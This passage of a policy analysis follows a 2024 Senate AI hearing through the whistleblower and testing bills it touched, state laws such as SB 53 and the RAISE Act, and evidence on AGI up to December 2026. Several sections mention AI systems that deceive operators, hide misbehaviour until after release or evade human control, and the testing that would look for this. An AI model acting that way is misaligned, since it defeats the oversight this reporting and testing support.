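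Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024), published the same day, led with the witnesses' call for oversight and quoted Saunders on how he could have stolen OpenAI's models. The next day, *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety, transparency* reported Harris's argument that a single federal law would benefit companies, which might otherwise have to comply with 50 different state laws. Both articles focused on regulation, as did most of the senators' questions.

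Some smaller publications made the estimate sound like inside information, although Saunders had not disclosed any secret progress. Geeky Gadgets wrote that he had "revealed" that OpenAI was closer to AGI than people had thought. The newsletter Natural 20 advertised his testimony as a leaked document, but he had given it at a public hearing and the committee had posted it online.

In October, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute used the hearing to argue for urgent action in an opinion piece for TIME. He called AGI "an impending reality" and wrote that whistleblowers had sounded the alarm about rapid progress towards it. He was more careful about the date, attributing it to some figures in AI, including Saunders.

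Haggstrom mentioned the 10% figure in a blog post four days after the hearing. He found much of the testimony "deeply troubling" and urged people to watch the whole two-hour, 13-minute recording or read the transcript.

Marcus had published his disagreement with Saunders about AGI in August, but the clearest sceptical reply came from Mitchell, who was on the panel. The Decoder and TechTarget reported other parts of her testimony but left out her doubts about AGI. TechTarget opened its article by reporting that former OpenAI, Google and Meta employees had testified about the threat of AI reaching human-level intelligence. That description includes Mitchell, the only former Google employee on the panel.

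## What lawmakers did afterwards

The four witnesses disagreed about AGI but asked Congress for many of the same things, including whistleblower protections, third-party testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight. Senators later introduced one bill on whistleblowing and another on testing, but both were still in committee in mid-2026. By then, California and New York had passed laws that met some of the requests.

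### Why a whistleblower might have no protection

In 2024, no federal statute required companies to test whether a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, so skipping that test was legal. Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, so it might not have protected an engineer who reported the skipped test.

Toner explained the problem in an exchange that Whistleblower Network News transcribed. An employee with a safety concern would have to guess whether it was financial enough to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets and takes whistleblower reports. She said the need for protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". If Congress made a test compulsory, skipping it would be illegal and ordinary protections would be more likely to apply.

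Saunders wanted the law to protect people who report a suspected risk to society, even if the company has broken no law. He said employees also needed to know whom to contact, because it was unclear which parts of the government could understand a problem and act on it. Mitchell had taught herself the difference between whistleblowing and breaking a confidentiality agreement. She wanted an agency that people could call with a hypothetical question before they risked their jobs.

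In her written testimony, Mitchell pointed out that whistleblower protections can be easy to evade. Many American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a company can punish a whistleblower and claim it acted for another reason. As far as she could tell, this made existing protections "virtually meaningless".

Under OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, former employees who criticised the company risked losing their shares. After news reports revealed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from them and said it would not take back their shares.

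The open letter that Saunders attached to his testimony, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, came out the next month. It asks AI companies for four promises:

1. They will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money or shares that employees have earned.
2. They will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
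3. They will support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last promise is the most demanding for a company. The signatories accepted that employees should try the anonymous process first, once one exists, and should not release secrets unnecessarily. But an employee and a company could disagree about when the process has failed. An employee might report a security flaw, hear nothing for a month and go to a newspaper while engineers were still fixing it, and the article could help an attacker. The promises would also be voluntary, and Harris had warned the senators not to rely on voluntary measures.

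### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who by then chaired the full Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. The bill would close much of the gap that Toner described. It would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, and people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that the violation or failure had happened.

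The bill separately protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. An employee who found a flaw like those Saunders described at OpenAI could report it without showing that it was illegal or that a thief had used it.

Current and former employees and contractors could take their concerns to a regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor. If an employer retaliated, they could complain to the Labor Department and generally go to court if it had not decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses.

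These protections extend beyond companies trying to build AGI. A nurse who reported that a hospital was ignoring dangerous errors by its cancer-screening software might qualify. That makes the bill useful against the present harms that concerned Mitchell and Harris.

No contract could waive these rights, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not stop a former employee from telling Congress about a danger. But the U.S. Senate bill does not list journalists or the public among the people an employee can tell. It covers disclosures like Saunders's testimony, but not his podcast interviews. A promise not to criticise a company in public might therefore remain enforceable, although the letter's signatories wanted companies to stop asking for such promises.

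The words "substantial and specific" are another limit. A general fear that AGI will arrive before anyone can control it, which was close to Saunders's reason for resigning, might not be specific enough. A report that managers had cancelled a particular test to meet a launch date would be more likely to qualify.

The bill also lacks the point of contact that Saunders and Mitchell wanted. The Labor Department would handle complaints about retaliation, but employees would still have to work out which agency could understand a problem with a model.

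The original co-sponsors of Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act were Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. BillTrack50 also lists Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, names Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu as the sponsors of a companion bill in the House.

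The bill has support from both parties but has not advanced. The Senate referred it to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee the day Grassley introduced it. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a later release from Grassley's office, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed it as in committee in July 2026.

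### From the Blumenthal–Hawley framework to a testing bill

Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework for an AI law in September 2023, a year before the hearing. Saunders told them its independent oversight body and transparency requirements would be important steps. Harris thought the framework already contained many of the answers, and singled out its proposals to hold companies liable for their products and to put hard-to-remove records of origin in AI-generated content. But the framework was only an outline, which the senators still had to turn into law.

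On 29 September 2025, they introduced a bill that took up part of it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is mainly about testing. It is much narrower than the framework that Blumenthal described at the hearing:

| Subject | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Licences for companies developing high-risk AI | No licences, but the Energy Department would recommend licensing requirements |
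| Oversight | An independent body with expertise in AI | A testing programme in the Energy Department |
| Transparency | Duties on developers of high-risk AI | Developers would give the department information on request |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks and disclosure | No provision |
| Liability | Companies liable for breaches of privacy and civil rights and for other harm | Fines for failing to take part in the programme or releasing a system without doing so |

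The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Developers would have to take part if they used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a system. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing 500 trillion calculations a second, about 231 days to do that many. The department could ask for a system's code, training data and weights. Anyone who refused, or who released a system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

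The bill treats the release of an open model as deployment, so it follows Harris's advice not to exempt such models. It also covers developers who have only taken steps to start training a system, so the department could begin asking questions before a company had a product to sell.

Testers would look for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive its operators, help a foreign adversary build a weapon or threaten critical infrastructure. They would also consider whether it could seriously damage civil liberties, competition and labour markets. They would try to get around the system's restrictions with methods at least as good as those real attackers would use, and then give the developer a formal report.

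But a system would not have to pass, so a company could cooperate fully, learn that its model was dangerous and still release it without breaking this law. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) says that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers or their systems. The review nevertheless calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines, and predicts that it will become active regulation. The bill also provides no new money, which could be a serious problem because the department would need testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers.

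Saunders had asked for third-party testing before and after release, with the results shared. Testing by the Energy Department would be independent of the developer, which is much of what he wanted. But other outside groups would conduct assessments only "to the extent feasible", and the bill does not specifically require new tests after a release.

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes Blumenthal as saying the programme would give the public the information it needed. The bill requires reports to developers and to Congress but does not require the department to publish anything. Much of the testing would be classified. Secrecy makes sense for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but it would make it harder for outside researchers to check whether the tests were any good.

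The 10²⁶ threshold is easy to apply but measures danger imperfectly. OpenAI had shown with o1 that a model can do better when it spends more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. Developers may also find ways to get the same ability from less training. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The department might therefore know that a smaller model was dangerous and have no power to make its developer take part.

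Some of the bill's other definitions are very broad. For example, it counts any behaviour contrary to an AI system's instructions as a loss-of-control scenario. Read literally, that includes a chatbot writing four paragraphs when asked for three. Testers would have to decide which failures were serious, so two teams could report very different risks for the same model.

### How the testing bill treats AGI

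The testing bill never uses the term AGI, though it describes AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". It instead defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
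- It may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The first two are close to the definition of AGI that Saunders gave the senators. OpenAI had used "superintelligence" for something far beyond AGI, but a system that only matched people at most tasks could meet the bill's definition if it might also be able to modify itself in this way. If such a system seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose ways for the government to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization".

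The bill therefore does not depend on a particular date for AGI, but its schedule would matter a great deal if Saunders's early date proved right. The department would have 360 days from enactment to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and would then update it at least once a year. To have the first plan by the end of his three-year window on 17 September 2027, Congress would have had to enact the bill by 22 September 2026. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the plan would not be due until 27 December. Congress would still have to turn the plan's recommendations into law.

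The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Seven years would cover Saunders's five-year case but not his ten-year one.

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee rather than the Judiciary Committee, which had held the AI hearings. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the bill's latest action.

### Transparency rules and the state laws

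Toner had the most detailed proposals on transparency. She wanted developers of high-stakes AI to disclose information about their training data, tests, risk management, internal use of models and real-world incidents. She also wanted them to disclose the safety case for each system, meaning the argument and evidence that it is safe enough. These disclosures would help the government notice changes in AI before it had to respond to them.

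She suggested that Congress start by writing into law some reporting requirements that the Commerce Department had proposed six days before the hearing. The proposal was based on an executive order by President Biden. That order was much easier to undo than a statute would have been, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Toner also wanted a federal authority to license independent auditors, and laws requiring audits for some AI systems. Companies could show confidential information to an auditor without revealing it to competitors. Mitchell compared these audits to financial ones, in which outsiders check a company's records under a confidentiality agreement.

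California's legislature had already passed SB 1047, a bill with some of these measures. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor each year. The bill would also have protected employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had broken no law.

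Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, 12 days after the hearing. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting. Mitchell had similarly argued that safety depends on what a system is for, though she had not opposed the bill at the hearing.

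Exactly a year later, on the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model (one of the most capable models). They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law meets part of Toner's request for transparency but does not require the independent audits that SB 1047 would have required.

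SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the danger is illegal. This is narrower than what Saunders asked for, because it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone in the sales department who saw the same evidence as the safety team might not be protected. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, which was one of the requests in the *Right to Warn* letter.

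New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office. The office is part of the state's existing Department of Financial Services, but it is closer to the oversight body in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework than anything Congress has enacted. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

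These laws could improve safety practices well beyond the two states, because anyone can read a safety plan that a company publishes for California. They do less to check whether the plan is any good. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework when Saunders and Toner testified, and they complained that a company under commercial pressure might not follow its own rules.

### Federal pressure on state laws and the White House accord

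While the federal bills were pending, some Republicans tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. Blackburn, who had questioned Toner at the hearing, sponsored the amendment to remove the provision, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on 1 July.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit could discourage other states from acting. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill has no clause that overrides state law.

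Harris had told the senators that a single federal law would be easier for companies to follow than 50 state laws. This supports replacing state rules with a federal one, but not overriding them while Congress has no rule of its own, which would leave only the voluntary promises he had called a myth.

The White House then arranged another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, after a summer of serious AI incidents, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An external auditor is much closer to what Toner and Mitchell requested than a company's own assurance. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but not the daily fines in the testing bill.

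### Whether the hearing influenced the bills

Neither federal bill's text mentions the hearing or any of the witnesses, and neither do the press releases announcing the bills, although the timing could suggest that the testimony led to the bills.

The best evidence that the testimony had some influence is that three of the whistleblower bill's six original sponsors, Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar, had questioned the witnesses eight months earlier. The bill also protects reports of dangers that are not illegal, as Saunders and Toner had asked, and reports of flaws that could lead to the theft of a model.

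But the bill had other likely sources. Senator Chuck Grassley's office cited as background a letter he had sent to Altman in August 2024, the month before the hearing, about OpenAI's confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. Stephen Kohn of the National Whistleblower Center said the bill "answers the call" for AI whistleblower protections, but didn't say whose call. The *Right to Warn* letter had already made the case for them in June 2024. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the decades-old law that protects federal employees.

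The testing bill is more closely connected to the testimony because the senators who ran the hearing wrote it. Saunders had warned them that an AI system might hide misbehaviour until after its release, and their bill includes testing for deception. The testimony probably had some effect on them. But their framework was already a year old when he testified, and he urged them to carry out parts of it, so the hearing may have strengthened a view they already held.

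The state laws are even harder to attribute to the testimony. California's legislature passed SB 1047 before the hearing. After vetoing it, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on new rules, and their 2025 report helped shape SB 53. Harris helped draft two other California laws, on election deepfakes, but Newsom signed both on the day Harris testified, so the testimony could not have prompted them.

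The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the 2024 hearing has no written answers from witnesses, although the printed record of its September 2023 AI hearing includes them. According to Hendrix's transcript, Blumenthal closed the 2024 hearing without setting a deadline for written questions. Such questions might have shown which proposals the senators took seriously.

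## The estimates against events up to December 2026

By early December 2026, about 26 of the 36 months after the hearing had passed. No developer had shown that a system met OpenAI's definition of AGI, although some executives said AGI had arrived. Saunders had also estimated at least a 10% chance of something that could be catastrophically dangerous. There was a stronger case that this had happened, because OpenAI had by then given one of its models its highest risk rating for cyberattacks.

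### How long AI systems can work alone

OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous, so one relevant measure is the length of the tasks an AI system can finish without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives them tasks, mostly in software, that people have also attempted. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. METR calls this the system's 50% time horizon.

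In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon at under four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It later cut some recent estimates by up to 20%, and in November it published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that the newest models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. One of those models was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September.

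If the trend continues from Astra's release, the horizon would be about ten 40-hour working weeks in September 2027, when Saunders's window closes if counted from the hearing, and a full working year in about May 2028. But a system with that 50% horizon would still fail about half of tasks that long. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row, each with an even chance of success, the system would finish about one project in a thousand.

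The horizons are uncertain because METR doesn't know exactly how long people need for each task. For some tasks only a few people succeeded, and for others nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied these human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 or 92. At the current rate of doubling, that error would shift the date when AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

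A tenfold increase in task length also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in METR's chart was therefore less impressive than it looked, but the recent growth is in a range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

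A bigger problem is that a computer can check the answer in most of METR's tasks, which was also the main weakness of o1's contest results as evidence for AGI. METR added some tasks that need judgement to its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The full title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

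### AI research as a test of real work

AI companies can also count how often their employees' AI agents complete assigned tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. The intern was an achievement, but it needed too much supervision to be called highly autonomous.

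OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November, gives newer figures. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The results varied widely with the kind of work:

| Research task at OpenAI | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
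| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that employees might have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if employees began handing over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid work the agents were bad at.

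A Russian-language article on iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), describes a survey of 101 research staff in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the agents. But specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher said he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

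These figures look much worse if the work has to be reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

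Part of this gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times at 80% success. At 50% the gap is somewhat smaller, since OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, but a few hours is far short of a working week. So METR's horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent could do a particular employee's job unsupervised.

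The strongest evidence for an early date comes from Anthropic. By November 2026, METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or three times. METR also estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

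If each model helps researchers build the next one sooner, progress could keep speeding up, and an extrapolation at a constant rate would put AGI too late. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and used the models mostly as assistants.

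Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that its index might exaggerate the gains, because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier rate might have been unusually low. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The finding makes Saunders's date more plausible but doesn't show that it is right, because even if the pace has doubled, nobody knows how much work remains before AGI.

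### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

Some people thought AGI had already arrived with GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI launched it on 3 September, Greg Brockman, the company's president, welcomed people to the "AGI era". Speaking for himself, he told an interviewer, "I do think we're there". Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

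The best evidence for them was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments made by the nonprofit ARC Prize. An AI system gets no instructions in words. It has to explore, work out what the goal is and plan how to reach it. In March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize tested Astra in September and reported two scores:

- 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments, which works the same way for every developer's models.
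- 99.9% with a harness that also preserves Astra's reasoning from one request to the next.

The first score is fairer for comparing companies, but the second may be a better guide to what Astra can do in a product designed for it, since people also remember their plans between moves. On either score, the improvement in six months was very large. The test is closer to Toner's definition of AGI than to OpenAI's, because a system could pass it and still be unable to keep a company's books for a year.

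ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and OpenAI did not formally declare that it was. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, called Astra "proto-AGI". He thought it had made major advances in working independently and learning quickly, but saw no evidence that it outperformed people at most economically valuable work, which the definition Saunders gave the senators requires.

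The argument restarted in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Inc. Russia reports that the original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. By 27 November, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks, and the main ones succeeded. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a proof, had not yet recognised this one.

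Elon Musk said the proof meant superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*. His example doesn't rule out AGI under OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to do most, but not all, valuable work. The proof doesn't establish AGI either, because it was a task whose result a computer could check, as with o1's contest programs.

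### How much paid work AI does

No available statistic measures the share of paid work that AI can do better than people. The closest ones measure how companies use AI and what has changed as a result. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

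Programming shows a similar gap between activity and results. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. AI seems to have sped up writing code much more than the other parts of producing software that people want.

Companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so weak economic effects don't prove that AGI is far away. Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation at OpenAI, which has early access to its own models, skilled staff and strong reasons to automate its research. Yet its agents still fail to finish more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone. If Astra were better than people at most paid work, OpenAI should have been among the first to see the effects.

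### What would count as catastrophically dangerous

Saunders's two examples of danger were help for novices making biological weapons and unprecedented cyberattacks. Depending on how strictly someone reads them, the event he gave at least a 10% chance has either happened already or has yet to be demonstrated:

| Possible test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A developer treats a model as High risk for biology | Met in July 2025, as a precaution |
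| An experiment shows that AI helps novices do the laboratory work | Not met by the 2026 trial |
| A developer rates a model Critical for cyberattacks | Met in September 2026 |
| An AI system causes a catastrophe | Has not happened |

The last test is stricter than what Saunders said, because he described a system that "could be" dangerous. The others are reasonable readings.

In July 2025, ten months after the hearing, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and other software. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology, the level for models that could help novices create biological threats. The company could no longer rule out that danger, but it said it was being cautious and had no definitive evidence that the system could give such help.

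A randomised trial published in 2026 tested the danger more directly. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the main set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

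That result is reassuring about those models, and it supports OpenAI's earlier argument that the need for hands-on skills is a real obstacle. But only about nine people across both groups succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but again the difference was not statistically significant. No published trial of this kind has used the much stronger models of 2026.

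Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more worrying. Anthropic concluded that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The finding doesn't exactly match Saunders's example of a novice with one biology course, but a group with money and trained staff may be more likely to succeed with a weapon to begin with.

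The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, one level above the "high risk" Saunders had mentioned. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI limited access to Astra's full cyber abilities and made the public version refuse advanced requests. Earlier in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several outside organisations during tests.

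Another possible sign came in early December. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and that the government and several large companies were urging a rapid change to stronger encryption. Mowshowitz thought it was a big deal but was waiting for the situation to clear up. It is too early to treat this as proof of a new AI capability.

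If OpenAI's rating of Astra is accurate, Saunders's event has probably happened, even with safeguards in place. The best remaining objection is about scale, which he never specified. A cyberattack might cost companies billions of dollars and still pose far less danger to humanity than Saunders associated with Critical systems in his 2024 essay.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasts of AGI still cover several decades, partly because people are forecasting different systems.

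*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used one of the strictest definitions of AGI, which required AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. The forecasting website Metaculus had separate questions for a weaker and a stronger system. The stronger one had to do well in long conversations, exams and programming, and assemble a model car with a robot.

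Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, imagined a rapid takeover of software work by AI. Naam describes its forecast on a scale like METR's:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
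| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", which must pass a set of language, exam and video game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including the robot task | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 scenario | AI does software tasks that take a person more than a year | By the end of 2027 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | AGI | 65% by 2028 |

The institute's strict definition explains some of the difference between 2050 and the earlier dates. An AI system that beat ordinary workers at most jobs but fell short of the best surgeons' diagnoses or lawyers' arguments could meet OpenAI's definition long before it met the institute's. The institute has also said that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially.

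The AI Futures Project's scenario is fairly close to METR's trend, in which AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year by about May 2028. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated that the length of these tasks doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months in the November report. But Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. So the forecast could roughly match METR's measurements and still be badly wrong about what happens inside companies.

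Inc. Russia reports that Legg raised his estimate from 50% to 65% in November but doesn't give his definition of AGI. Altman was even less specific at an Amazon event on 1 December. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he expected progress to accelerate again and said that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, a prediction that almost anything could satisfy.

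No median in the table that gives a date for a broadly capable system falls within Saunders's three-year window, which is consistent with his view that AGI would probably take longer. Legg's estimate and the pace of research at Anthropic are reasons to take the possibility of AGI by September 2027 seriously, but the unfinished tasks at OpenAI count against expecting it.

### Scoring the claims

If AGI hasn't arrived by September 2027, it will still be hard to say whether Saunders's 10% was a good estimate. A forecaster who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within three years would have given that outcome a 90% chance, and one who gave AGI a 1% chance would have given it 99%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 to 0.99, or about 0.91. A reader who began with no preference between the forecasters should then think it 48% likely that the first had the better estimate and 52% likely that the second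 did.

If the event happens, the ratio is 0.10 to 0.01, or ten to one, and the same reader should be 91% confident in the first forecaster. About 24 independent forecasts like this would have to pass without any of the events happening to give equally strong evidence for the second. The absence of AGI by September 2027 would therefore be almost no evidence that Saunders had exaggerated. Calling him wrong on that basis would be the same mistake as calling a forecast of a 10% chance of rain wrong because the day was dry.

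People who agree on every fact about Astra could still score the forecasts of a dangerous system differently, because the score depends mostly on the definition. Someone who accepts OpenAI's Critical rating as enough can already count the event as having happened and favour the 10% forecast over the 1% forecast by ten to one. Someone who is waiting for proof that AI helps novices make a weapon may end up slightly favouring the 1% forecast. Even an agreed outcome would score only the minimum probability Saunders gave.

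His statement that AGI was plausible in as little as three years can't be scored, because it included no probability. Readers can still ask whether the evidence in 2024 justified calling this plausible, but that can't be judged by when AGI arrives.

Toner's claim was about what people in AI companies believed, so a missed date can't refute it either. Anyone who firmly expected AGI by September 2025, the early end of the one-to-three-year range, was wrong, but Toner could still have reported their belief accurately. Checking her claim would require a staff survey or internal messages from 2024. Brockman's and Legg's recent remarks are little help, because they came after two more years of rapid progress.
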